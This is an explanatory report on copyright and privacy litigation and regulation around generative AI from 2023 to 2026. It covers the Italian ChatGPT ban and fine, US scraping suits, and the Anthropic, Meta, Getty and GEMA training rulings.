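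Calacanis later used Napster to make a different point. He expected the dispute over generative AI to end much as music's did between Napster and Spotify, when the industry replaced free copying with a licensed service that pays the owners. That outcome would change who gets paid, but any particular company could still fail, as Napster did.

Calacanis's other comparison, YouTube, fits his forecast badly, because the site he said had been "stopped dead" never closed. The media company Viacom and others sued it over videos users had uploaded without permission, and there were serious fears for its future in the late 2000s. YouTube responded by building Content ID, which detects copyrighted material in uploads, as All-In Predictions notes. Merchant listed YouTube among the technology companies' victories, because Google defeated the claim that the site profited from unlicensed videos. Anyone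 forecasting from YouTube's history should have expected years of litigation, new filters and a larger company.

The developers' supporters preferred the Betamax case. Universal Studios sued Sony because people could use Sony's Betamax video recorder to copy television programmes. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for Sony, holding that the maker of a machine with legitimate uses is not liable merely because some customers infringe with it. Within a few years the studios were earning more than before, since people with video recorders watched more films. McSherry told Estes that the Betamax case was a better precedent for the Times case than Napster, and that innovation would suffer if inventors needed permission from copyright owners.

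Betamax is an apt comparison for panic over a new technology, but it covers only part of the legal dispute. Sony did not copy any programmes to build its recorders, so the 1984 decision would not excuse the copies OpenAI made for training, though it could protect OpenAI when a user prompts ChatGPT to infringe.

Google Books is the closest precedent on that point. In 2004 Google began scanning whole library books without permission so that people could search them and see short extracts. The Authors Guild sued in 2005. Judge Denny Chin ruled for Google in 2013, finding that the search tool used the words in books "in a way they have not been used before", and an appeals court agreed in 2015. Google had copied the books for a commercial service, and it did not have to destroy any scans. Andreessen Horowitz and Merchant both treated the case as central to the AI companies' defence.

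The opponents answered with the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original. The appeals court had found that Google's extracts did not offer a "significant market substitute" for the books. The experts whom Allyn consulted thought OpenAI would have a hard time showing the same for ChatGPT, since a reader who gets the news from it may never visit the newspaper's website. Jeong also saw reason for caution because the Supreme Court never ruled on Google Books, its membership had changed since 2015, and its Warhol decision had put more weight on the market for the original than Jeong had seen in any earlier decision.

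## Privacy suits and regulators' orders, 2023 to 2026

A privacy regulator's order took ChatGPT offline in Italy nine months before The New York Times sued OpenAI. On 20 March 2023 a ChatGPT bug showed some users other people's details. *Squaring the Circle* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), by the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier, quotes OpenAI as saying the bug may have revealed payment-related information, such as names, email addresses and partial card numbers, for 1.2 per cent of the paying subscribers active in a nine-hour window. On 30 March the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Italy's data-protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy while it investigated.

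The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, and OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy. The Garante listed four suspected breaches of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR): OpenAI had not told people it was using their data, it had no evident legal basis for doing so, ChatGPT gave false information about real people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages. In February the regulator had temporarily banned Replika, a "virtual friend" chatbot, because it lacked safeguards for children.

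### Predictions that European law would rule out large models

On 7 April 2023, Ruschemeier made the broadest legal claim. She wrote that ChatGPT "seems to lack a suitable basis for authorising data processing altogether" and that the rights to correction and erasure "exist on paper but cannot be enforced". If both points were right, no developer could lawfully train a model on the open web. But she did not predict that regulators would act on either point. She doubted that a ban would balance the interests involved, and thought lawmakers should look for solutions outside data-protection law.

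Four days later, National Law Review's *Italian OpenAI* (2023) said that if developers could not lawfully build and expand their models, "the viability of AI might be called into question". Alexis Leautier, an AI expert at the French data-protection authority, said OpenAI could face fines and orders to delete its models and their training data if it could not show a legal basis, according to IAPP's *OpenAI could face GDPR compliance challenges*, which summarised an interview in MIT Technology Review.

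Other people expected the Italian order to spread. Ulrich Kelber, Germany's federal data-protection commissioner, said similar action was possible there "in principle", though VOA noted that he outlined no plans and that the German states would decide. Regulators in France and Ireland asked the Garante about its reasons. None of these forecasters gave a probability or a deadline.

Altman also warned in May 2023 that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU, as Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*. He was talking about the draft AI Act, a separate law on AI products, so the remark wasn't a privacy forecast. Two days later he withdrew it, telling followers that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", according to the German broadcaster DW.

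### Why scraped personal data is a legal problem

Consent and legitimate interest are the only legal grounds in the GDPR that could realistically cover text scraped from the open web. Consent is almost impossible to obtain from millions of strangers, particularly as it must cover a specific purpose. Legitimate interest requires the company to have a lawful aim and to need the data for it. If both conditions are met, a regulator then weighs the company's interests against those of the people concerned.

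Ruschemeier thought OpenAI would lose this comparison because people who post online don't expect a company to train a commercial model on their words. She also argued that legitimate interest can never justify using sensitive information, such as a person's health or religion, and scrapers collect that along with everything else.

The Garante weakened the first of these arguments within two weeks. Its conditions for lifting the order, published on 12 April in Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), required OpenAI to choose consent or legitimate interest as its basis for training on users' data, which suggests the regulator thought legitimate interest could apply. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that legitimate interest could justify training a model, depending on the facts. Fortune's *Europe's privacy watchdogs tell AI companies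 what they must do* (2024) reported that the guidance might give companies such as Meta enough clarity to launch new services, but that they would still face high hurdles.

Correcting and deleting personal data is a harder problem. If a chatbot gives the wrong birthday for a living person, its developer can't find and change an entry as it could in a database, because the answer comes from billions of weights that each also contribute to answers about other subjects. Filip Konopczyński, a lawyer at the Polish privacy group Panoptykon, told Valeski (2023), in *AI systems such as ChatGPT could be violating users' privacy under GDPR*, that "there isn't a specific piece of data that can be removed".

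A developer can delete a sentence about a person from its training data, but this only affects models trained afterward. Retraining the current model without the sentence is far too expensive to do for each request. The developer can also filter the output so that the chatbot refuses to discuss the person, and Konopczyński suggested a version of this for people who aren't public figures. A filter stops most of the harm, but it leaves the information in the weights and may block accurate answers.

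In April 2024 noyb, the organisation of Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems, filed a complaint with Austria's regulator because ChatGPT had given a false date of birth for him, according to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024). noyb also objected that OpenAI had not said what data it held about him or where it came from. One of its lawyers, De Graaf, argued in Decision Marketing's *Industry in peril as Schrems declares war on ChatGPT* that a developer could clearly keep records of its training data. A demand for this information is stronger than a demand for correction, because a developer could meet it without changing its model's weights.

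In May 2024, the regulators' joint taskforce on ChatGPT warned in a report that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*. Applied strictly, that rule would make any model unlawful if its developer could not remove one person's data from it. However, the taskforce called its views preliminary and did not order OpenAI to do anything.

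### Four weeks offline, and a fine that did not last

The Garante gave OpenAI until 30 April 2023 to meet its conditions. On 28 April it confirmed that the company had made changes (Clyde & Co, *ChatGPT faces further investigation from the EU and Beyond*, 2023), and ChatGPT returned to Italy after an absence of about four weeks. OpenAI had published a privacy notice, added an age check and let people object to the use of their data for training. The Garante let the service resume even though OpenAI had not solved the hardest part of the legal problem: it said it could not yet correct inaccurate statements and offered to erase them instead.

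The investigation continued for another eighteen months and ended with the Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), which became public that December. The regulator fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis, failed to inform people properly, not reported the March 2023 breach to the regulator, and launched without age checks. Part of the fine was for failing to run an earlier information campaign.

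The fine was below the statutory maximum and less than the €20 million that Italy had imposed on Clearview AI, which collects photographs of faces from the web to identify people. OpenAI still called it disproportionate, saying in a statement carried by ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* that it was nearly twenty times the company's Italian revenue in the relevant period. That implies Italian revenue of roughly €750,000, so leaving Italy would have cost OpenAI little compared with changing how it trained its models worldwide.

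OpenAI appealed the Italian data protection authority's order. The court suspended the order on 21 March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The judges considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, which concerned who had the power to punish the company. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains the reasoning.

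Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with a main base in one EU country answers to that country's regulator for its activities across the Union. A company with no base in the EU can face every national regulator at once. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT. It set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised the subsidiary as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. Italy's Garante issued its fine nine months later.

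The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before February 2024, and it passed only the continuing ones to Ireland. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board under which pending cases move to the new lead regulator when a company establishes itself in the EU. Regulators in other countries had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland. The court also objected that the Garante's approach would require a regulator to decide what kind of breach had occurred before it knew whether it had power over the case.

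The judges did not decide whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT lawfully, so the annulment is not evidence against the 2023 forecasts on that point. The Garante said in March that it could not decide on an appeal before seeing the court's full reasoning. *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that the court published it on 28 May. ADVANT Nctm wrote in June that the ruling had ended the Italian part of the case "for now" and that it expected the Irish regulator to examine the substance.

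The ruling does make it less likely that several countries will block a chatbot one after another, as Kelber's remarks had suggested they might. Once a developer has a recognised EU base, a national regulator can generally act alone only on purely local matters or in an emergency, and its emergency measures last at most three months. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* noted this advantage when OpenAI moved its European users to the Irish company. For developers without such a base, the risk of a national block like Italy's in 2023 has not fallen.

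Investigations elsewhere have produced even less. Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened inquiries into ChatGPT in 2023, and France received at least five complaints. But Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reported that by March 2026 no regulator apart from the Garante, including the Austrian regulator handling noyb's complaint, had published a final decision on the chatbot's launch. It also noted that a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million privacy fine against Amazon within days of the Rome ruling. The judges largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

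### What regulators stopped without a fine

European regulators had more effect when they asked a company to pause, or went to court to make it do so.

| Service or model | Where | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Italy | The chatbot | Temporary ban from February 2023 |
| ChatGPT | Italy | The chatbot | About four weeks, to 28 April 2023 |
| Meta's language models | EU and neighbouring states | Training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts | June 2024 to May 2025 |
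| Grok, the chatbot on X | EU and neighbouring states | Training on users' public posts | Permanently, under a September 2024 agreement |
| DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot | Italy | The chatbot | From January 2025, and still banned in March 2026 |

Meta paused its training plans after talks with the Irish Data Protection Commission. Over the next eleven months, the Commission asked the European Data Protection Board for the opinion on legitimate interest, and Meta rewrote its notices, made it easier for users to object, and added technical measures to remove identifying details and filter output. Meta then resumed training. The pause had delayed the work and reduced the data Meta could use.

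X, the social network whose sister company xAI makes Grok, was less willing to negotiate. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the High Court in Dublin for an urgent order to stop X using Europeans' public posts for training. Cross-Border Data Forum described this as the first time a lead regulator had used such powers over AI. X agreed to stop permanently and the case ended in September, with Grok still available. In February 2026 the Commission opened a new inquiry into whether X had complied with the GDPR when users prompted Grok to generate sexualised images of real people, including children.

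DeepSeek had the longest interruption. The Italian regulator blocked it because the company failed to engage with the GDPR's requirements, whereas OpenAI had promised to cooperate at once. Both companies had trained their models on enormous amounts of web text, which suggests that a company's response mattered at least as much as its training methods. The ban covers only Italy, and DeepSeek has continued to develop models.

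### The American scraping suits

On 28 June 2023, sixteen plaintiffs filed a privacy suit over generative AI against OpenAI and Microsoft in San Francisco, accusing the companies of collecting the data of millions of people without consent. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) called it the first significant class action of its kind. Clarkson Law Firm's 157-page *Class Action Complaint* (2023) treated scraping as both theft and an invasion of privacy. The plaintiffs asked the court to freeze commercial access to OpenAI's products until the company had put safeguards in place.

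Bloomberg Law's *First OpenAI Web-Scraping Class Action Voluntarily Dismissed* (2023) reported that the plaintiffs dropped the suit on 15 September but kept the right to file again. Judge Chhabria dismissed a similar suit against OpenAI and Microsoft on 24 May 2024 in a two-page ruling. He wrote that the 204-page complaint contained so many "unnecessary and distracting allegations" that he could hardly tell whether the claims were adequate. Brittain (2024) reported that the plaintiffs could amend the complaint and that their lawyer promised to do so with "precision and brevity".

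Google faced the same kind of claim over its chatbot Bard from 11 July 2023. Its lawyers told the court that the plaintiffs wanted to "take a sledgehammer" to generative AI, according to Law360's *J. L. et al v. Alphabet Inc. et al* (2023). According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), the judge also dismissed this complaint on 6 June 2024, citing Chhabria's concerns and the overlap between the two cases, and gave the plaintiffs 21 days to rewrite it.

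The Google suit survived as a copyright case. BFA Law's *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation* lists it under the original case number, but the consolidated complaint of December 2024 seeks payment for authors and visual artists whose registered works Google used. In February 2026 the judge was considering whether to certify them as a class, and the hearing focused on the many licences Google already holds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026). Such plaintiffs can seek statutory damages without proving a loss, whereas privacy plaintiffs must still show an injury.

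Plaintiffs were still struggling with that requirement in 2026. In July a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by users who accused Google of switching on its Gemini assistant without their consent, because they had not shown an injury. They could try again, according to Mealey's *AI Privacy Suit Against Google Dismissed For Lack Of Alleged Specific Harm* (2026). Another suit accuses OpenAI of sharing ChatGPT users' prompts with other companies. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026) in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. Neither suit challenges web scraping, so even a win for the plaintiffs would not affect the models' main source of text.

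One forecast from this period has held up well. In September 2023, K&L Gates observed in *Recent Trends in Generative Artificial Intelligence Litigation in the United States* that courts seemed reluctant to hold AI developers liable and were sceptical of plaintiffs' rhetoric about world-ending dangers. It added that many complaints lacked the factual and technical detail they needed to proceed.

### Deleting the model

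Privacy law offered one remedy that could have destroyed a leading model, algorithmic disgorgement, in which the Federal Trade Commission makes a company delete algorithms built from improperly obtained data. In March 2022 WeightWatchers agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete data that Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children, had collected without parents' permission, along with any algorithms built from that data. Everalbum had accepted a similar order in 2021 over face-recognition software that it trained on users' pictures.

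Lawyers took a remedy for small apps seriously as a threat to ChatGPT because OpenAI depends on its models far more than WeightWatchers depended on Kurbo's algorithms. The penalty was trivial for WeightWatchers, which could delete those algorithms and still run its business. OpenAI sells access to its models, and could not easily replace one that had taken months and a great deal of computing power to train. Under the "no bad bytes" rule, an order would also cover later models if OpenAI had trained them on the same data.

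The FTC would first have needed to show that OpenAI obtained the data unlawfully. WeightWatchers had broken a specific rule on children's data, and Everalbum had misled its own customers. A company that copies public web pages has usually made no promise to the people named on them. The FTC began investigating OpenAI in July 2023 with a 20-page demand for records on the March bug and on false statements about people. It appears never to have announced a complaint or settlement.

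No regulator has ordered the deletion of a leading general-purpose model. The Garante came closest to having grounds to do so when it found that OpenAI had no adequate basis for training ChatGPT, but it fined the company and ordered a publicity campaign instead. Deletion has proved difficult even for ordinary records, which a company can erase without changing a model. In the Times's copyright case, a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

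## What courts ruled on AI training, 2023 to 2025

US copyright suits against AI developers rose from 16 in February 2024 to more than forty by late 2025, by Samuelson's and Wolters Kluwer's counts. No judge decided whether training a generative model is fair use until June 2025, more than two and a half years after the programmers sued over Copilot. Judge Bibas had rejected Ross's fair use defence in February 2025, but Ross's tool found existing court opinions and did not generate new text.

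### What judges dismissed in 2023 and 2024

Most rulings in the first two years came on motions to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Plaintiffs who fail usually get a chance to rewrite the complaint.

Judges dismissed many of the claims in the early complaints, because the lawyers had included every claim that might fit. The authors who sued Meta made six claims, including negligence and unfair competition. After the first round, only the claim that Meta had directly copied their books remained, and Meta had not asked Judge Chhabria to dismiss it.

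Most of the others failed because of three problems. The simplest was a lack of copyright registration. In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed the copyright claims of two of the three artists suing Stability AI because they had not registered their works. The third, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, had registered some of hers, and Orrick let her proceed with her claim that Stability had copied them to train its image generator.

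Plaintiffs had more trouble when they lacked evidence about output. Several argued that everything a model produces infringes because the model learned from their work. Orrick doubted this, and Chhabria rejected it in November 2023 because the authors had not identified any output that resembled their books. In February 2024 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed a similar claim by authors against OpenAI for the same reason. The music publishers suing Anthropic wanted to hold the company liable for its users' infringement, but according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), they could only allege that unidentified users might prompt Claude for lyrics. Judge Lee dismissed those claims in March 2025 with permission to amend, in the same ruling that refused an injunction.

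Claims about the removal of copyright notices, which were behind the $9 billion figure in the Copilot case, also fared badly. To win, a plaintiff must show that the defendant knew removing the notice would help or hide an infringement. In 2024 Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the programmers' claim because they had not shown that Copilot reproduced their code identically, though he let them continue with a claim that the companies had breached open-source licences. That November, Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed a suit by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet against OpenAI because they had not shown any concrete harm. Another judge in the same courthouse allowed The Intercept, also a news site, to keep part of its claim.

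In the Meta case, a claim about copyright notices survived until the fair use ruling, then failed because of that ruling. Chhabria (2025) reasoned on 27 June that a company cannot intend to help an infringement if the copying it had in mind was fair use and the company believed it was.

The dismissals mostly removed secondary claims. The central accusation, that developers copied registered works to train their models, survived in the main suits, often because the developers preferred to contest it later with evidence. None of these rulings could have taken a model offline, because refusing to dismiss a claim only lets it continue.

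### Bartz v. Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. Anthropic asked for a ruling on fair use before the judge decided whether to certify a class. Judge Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025).

Anthropic obtained many of its books from pirate collections. Early in 2021 Ben Mann, one of its founders, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. The company then downloaded at least five million copies from the shadow library Library Genesis and, in July 2022, at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of buying or licensing them.

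In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, formerly of Google's book-scanning project, to get "all the books in the world" by other means. Turvey wrote to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team instead spent many millions of dollars on print books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic put the scans and pirated files into one central library, which it meant to keep for ever, and engineers chose different sets of books from it for different models.

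Anthropic copied each chosen book several more times to prepare it for training, and the authors said each finished model also kept a compressed copy. Alsup assumed they were right, because on Anthropic's motion he had to accept their version of disputed facts. He still ruled for Anthropic on training, so his conclusion does not depend on the models containing no copies.

Alsup's main step was to treat the copying as three separate uses and to test each one against the four factors.

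| Factor | Training | Scanning purchased books | Keeping pirated books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | For Anthropic | For Anthropic | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount taken | For Anthropic | For Anthropic | Against |
| Effect on the market | For Anthropic | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Alsup found the purpose of training transformative, "spectacularly so". He compared a model to a person who reads the classics, absorbs how they work and writes something different. He reasoned that people may have to pay to get a book, but nobody charges them each time they remember it or draw on it. He said the ruling against Ross was different because Ross had copied a database to build a tool that did the same job.

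The court found the scanning fair on narrower grounds, because Anthropic had bought each print copy and destroyed it after scanning it, so the number of copies did not increase, and no one outside the company received a copy.

Alsup rejected Anthropic's fair use defense for its pirated library because he did not accept that later training could justify it. Anthropic had kept books it had decided never to use for training, and engineers could open them for other purposes. Alsup quoted a concession by the company's lawyer: "You can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose".

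The second factor counted against Anthropic for all of its copying, because the books were expressive works and the company had chosen them for the quality of the writing. On the third factor, Alsup cared less that Anthropic had copied whole books than how much of them reached the public. Training a model takes billions of words, and he thought it reasonable to use millions of books even though the company did not need any particular one.

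The authors' best argument, under the fourth factor, was that models trained on books would produce an explosion of competing books. Alsup assumed this was true but held that it did not matter. He wrote that teaching schoolchildren to write well would have the same result, and that copyright does not protect authors from competition.

Alsup gave a similar answer on licence fees. Anthropic had repeated the shutdown forecast as a legal argument, telling him that negotiating with so many owners would cost more than the books were worth to it and might lead it to stop developing the technology. Alsup assumed that a market for training licences could develop but held that authors had no right to its income, so he did not have to decide whether Anthropic was right.

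Alsup's ruling on training did not extend to infringing output, which he wrote would make "a different case". Filters between the model and the user kept Claude from repeating the authors' books, and the authors did not claim otherwise. The ruling therefore left room for plaintiffs with better examples of regurgitation, such as newspapers and music publishers.

Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated copies and the resulting damages. He ordered nothing against Claude, and no model went offline. He then certified a class, and Anthropic settled for about $1.5 billion. According to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, the settlement resolves only past liability for pirated works.

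### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2025), in which thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, had sued Meta over its Llama models. He wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would likely be illegal in most cases, but he ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not presented meaningful evidence that Llama would harm the market for their books.

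Meta first tried to license books for training, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But individual authors, not publishers, generally held the right to license books for this use. Some publishers did not reply, and only one quoted a price. In spring 2023, after the question was escalated to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, Meta decided to train on books it had already downloaded from LibGen. In early 2024 it added Anna's Archive, a compilation of several shadow libraries.

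Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative, because people read novels for pleasure but use Llama to edit emails or write code. Meta's commercial motive weighed slightly against fair use. The company expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years.

The second factor favoured the authors. Meta argued that its models had learned only statistics about language, which copyright does not protect. Chhabria disagreed because the statistics described word choice, word order and syntax, which are how writers express themselves. He gave the factor little weight, as courts usually do. The third factor favoured Meta, because training on a whole book improves a model more than training on half of it.

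That left the market. Chhabria set out three ways in which training might harm it.

- *Regurgitation.* A model might reproduce the books, so that people read them there without paying. Meta's expert tried to provoke this with prompts designed for the purpose and never got more than 50 words or punctuation marks from any of the authors' books. The authors' own expert reached that length in 60 per cent of tests on the model most prone to it.
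- *Lost licences.* Authors might lose the fees they could have charged for training. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because every unlicensed use deprives an owner of a fee for that use, so the factor would always favour the owner.
- *Market dilution.* A flood of AI-written books might cost human authors sales.

Chhabria thought plaintiffs would often win on market dilution. Earlier fair use disputes had usually compared one work with one other, and a single similar book could not do much damage, but a language model can produce millions. He expected little effect on an established name such as Agatha Christie, but thought large numbers of AI-generated mysteries could keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. News, gardening guides and ordinary romance novels seemed more exposed.

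Meta objected that only infringing output should count as harm. Chhabria answered that a machine-written romance replaces a human-written one when a reader buys it instead, even if it doesn't infringe. He considered the earlier cases that protected competitors different because those competitors had copied software only to learn how it worked, whereas Llama writes better because it was trained on good writing.

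The theory is also hard to prove. It requires comparing the market effects of a model trained on copyrighted books with those of the same kind of model trained without them. The comparison can't be with a world without language models, because a model trained only on out-of-copyright books might also flood the market.

The thirteen authors had offered almost nothing on dilution, which they did not mention in their complaint or in their own request for summary judgment. One of their experts cited reports of AI-written books on Amazon, but did not show that Llama could write such books, that they competed with these authors' books, or that sales had fallen. Meta's expert had looked for an effect on sales after the release of Llama 3 and found none. Chhabria therefore granted Meta summary judgment on training, but stressed that the authors had "made the wrong arguments".

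He did not need his long discussion of dilution to decide the case, and other judges are free to ignore it. The ruling binds only the thirteen authors who sued, because Meta chose to have fair use decided before any class was certified. Others whose books were used to train Llama can still sue.

#### "The straight face test"

Chhabria addressed the shutdown forecast more directly than any other judge in these cases. Meta had argued that the public would suffer if developers had to pay for training text, and he took this to mean that losing in court would stop the technology. He called that "ridiculous" and later wrote that it "doesn't pass the straight face test".

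He reasoned that a developer without a fair use defence could continue if it got permission, and that a company expecting trillions of dollars in revenue would find a way to buy it. If developers chose to use only out-of-copyright books, that would show they had never needed the copyrighted ones so badly. He accepted that some companies might move more slowly or earn less. In the terms used for the forecasts, he predicted a constraint rather than a halt.

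This is a strong answer to Andreessen Horowitz's claim that liability would kill AI models, but it covers only future use. Buying licences now does not cancel statutory damages for books already copied, and the bankruptcy forecasts were based on those damages. Chhabria did not discuss whether a developer could afford to pay them.

The authors' complaint requested an injunction in general terms, but they never sought a preliminary one requiring Meta to take Llama offline, stop using their books, or retrain its models. Llama stayed available throughout.

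### Where the two judges disagreed

| Question | Alsup, on Anthropic | Chhabria, on Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Is training transformative? | Yes | Yes |
| Do lost fees for training licences count as harm? | No | No |
| Does market dilution count? | No, copyright does not prevent competition | Yes, and it will often decide the case |
| How should a court treat downloads from shadow libraries? | As a separate use from training | In light of the training they were for |
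| Who won on training? | Anthropic | Meta, for lack of evidence against it |

The law firm Fenwick's *Two federal courts rule that reproduction of books to train LLMs* identified dilution and pirated sources as the two disagreements that matter for developers. On dilution, Fenwick considered Alsup's view consistent with earlier decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above both judges. Chhabria read the same decisions more narrowly. He also rejected Alsup's comparison of AI training to teaching children to write, saying that this is nothing like building a product with which one person can generate countless competing books.

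Only a higher court can settle the disagreement between Alsup and Chhabria. Alsup is right that copyright has not traditionally protected authors from rivals who write in the same genre, but Chhabria is also right that no earlier copier could produce competing works on this scale. The Supreme Court has told judges to take account of changes in technology.

The judges disagreed less about piracy than the table suggests. Alsup doubted that a company could ever justify downloading a pirated book that it could have bought, but he expressly did not decide the case on that ground and relied instead on the permanent library. Chhabria found no evidence that Meta had kept books for anything except training and related experiments. A company that downloaded pirated books, trained on them and deleted them would probably have won before Chhabria but might have lost before Alsup.

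The difference affects what a developer must pay. Under Alsup's approach, a developer need only buy one second-hand copy of each book, as long as the product doesn't reproduce the text. Under Chhabria's, the developer also needs a licence if the author can prove market dilution.

But dilution is a poor fit for the large class actions that produce ruinous totals. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint* (2026), Chhabria observed that a romance writer and a celebrated memoirist would need different evidence, and he expected training claims to be largely individual. If a court cannot try them together, the number of works in the exposure formula stays small. The pirated-library claim against Anthropic did not have this problem, because every author could rely on the same downloads.

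### The Meta case since June 2025

One claim remained after Meta's victory. Meta had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people normally upload pieces of a file to others while downloading it. The authors alleged that Meta had thereby distributed their books, which is a separate infringement from copying them. A Meta engineer had written a script to stop uploads after a download finished, but it apparently did not stop them during the download.

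In March 2026 Chhabria "reluctantly" let the authors add a claim that Meta had contributed to infringement by the people who received those pieces. They could have made the claim in November 2024, and he called their excuse for the delay "a bunch of doubletalk". He allowed it mainly because other authors might otherwise have lost the right to bring the claim through the lawyers' mistake. On the same day the Supreme Court made it harder to hold a company responsible for infringement by others, and MLex expected the new claim to be tested against that ruling immediately.

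Meta answers that any uploading was part of a fair use, because BitTorrent works that way and was the only means of getting Anna's Archive in bulk. Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* reports that publishers in three related suits tried to disprove this by demanding records from Meta's competitors OpenAI and Anthropic of how they had set up their own BitTorrent software. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson refused the demand in September 2026 because the publishers' expert could examine the software instead. He did order Meta to hand over the logs of commands typed on its downloading servers.

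PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026) reports that Hixson went further on 19 October, ordering Meta to identify each person who approved the downloads and explain how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that it deleted in July 2023. Orders like these help plaintiffs prove wilful infringement, which raises the maximum award.

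The authors suing Meta have also tried to get the training ruling before the Ninth Circuit early. Their June 2026 request covered Meta's downloads for training but not dilution, which they reserved the right to appeal later, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026). Meta opposed the request. On 8 July, Chhabria decided to wait until he could send the question up with the related cases in a "tidy package", according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. No appeals court has therefore reviewed his dilution theory in this case, and none of the orders since June 2025 restricts Llama.

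### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images' London case against Stability AI was expected to settle whether training on copyrighted pictures breaks UK law. Getty dropped that claim before judgment because it had no evidence that Stability had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in the UK. It also dropped its claim about the generator's output after Stability blocked the prompts in question, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*.

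Getty was left with a less direct argument. UK law forbids importing or distributing an "infringing copy" of a work when the person doing so knows or has reason to believe that it is one. According to Adde's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2026), Getty argued that the Stable Diffusion model was such a copy because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled that an infringing copy could be an intangible article such as a model, but that Stable Diffusion's weights were not one because they had never stored Getty's photographs. IPWatchdog's *Mixed UK High Court Ruling Fails to Answer Fundamental Questions* (2025) attributed the gaps in the judgment largely to Getty's lack of evidence.

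Smith found that Stability had infringed Getty's trade marks, but the copyright claim produced no remedy and Stable Diffusion stayed on the market. In a later ruling on the consequences, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on copyright but refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. She also refused to attach a penal notice, which warns that disobeying an order may be contempt of court, and had the order record that she had not ruled on the abandoned training claim. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* listed the appeal as pending in 2026.

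A developer could take some comfort from this, mainly if it trains outside Britain. If its model's weights also don't hold recognisable copies, a British copyright owner has little to sue over. The outcome might differ for a company that trains in Britain, or for a model that has memorised the works.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

One week later, on 11 November 2025, the Munich I Regional Court ruled mostly for GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers. GEMA had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which the model had memorised and ChatGPT returned in response to simple requests.

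The court held that the models contained the lyrics, even though they existed there only as numerical weights. It reasoned that if a simple prompt reliably brings out a text, the model contains a copy of it in the legal sense. It held that the text ChatGPT displayed was a further infringement. The court also rejected OpenAI's argument that users were responsible for the output because they wrote the prompts, since the prompts were little more than requests for the lyrics.

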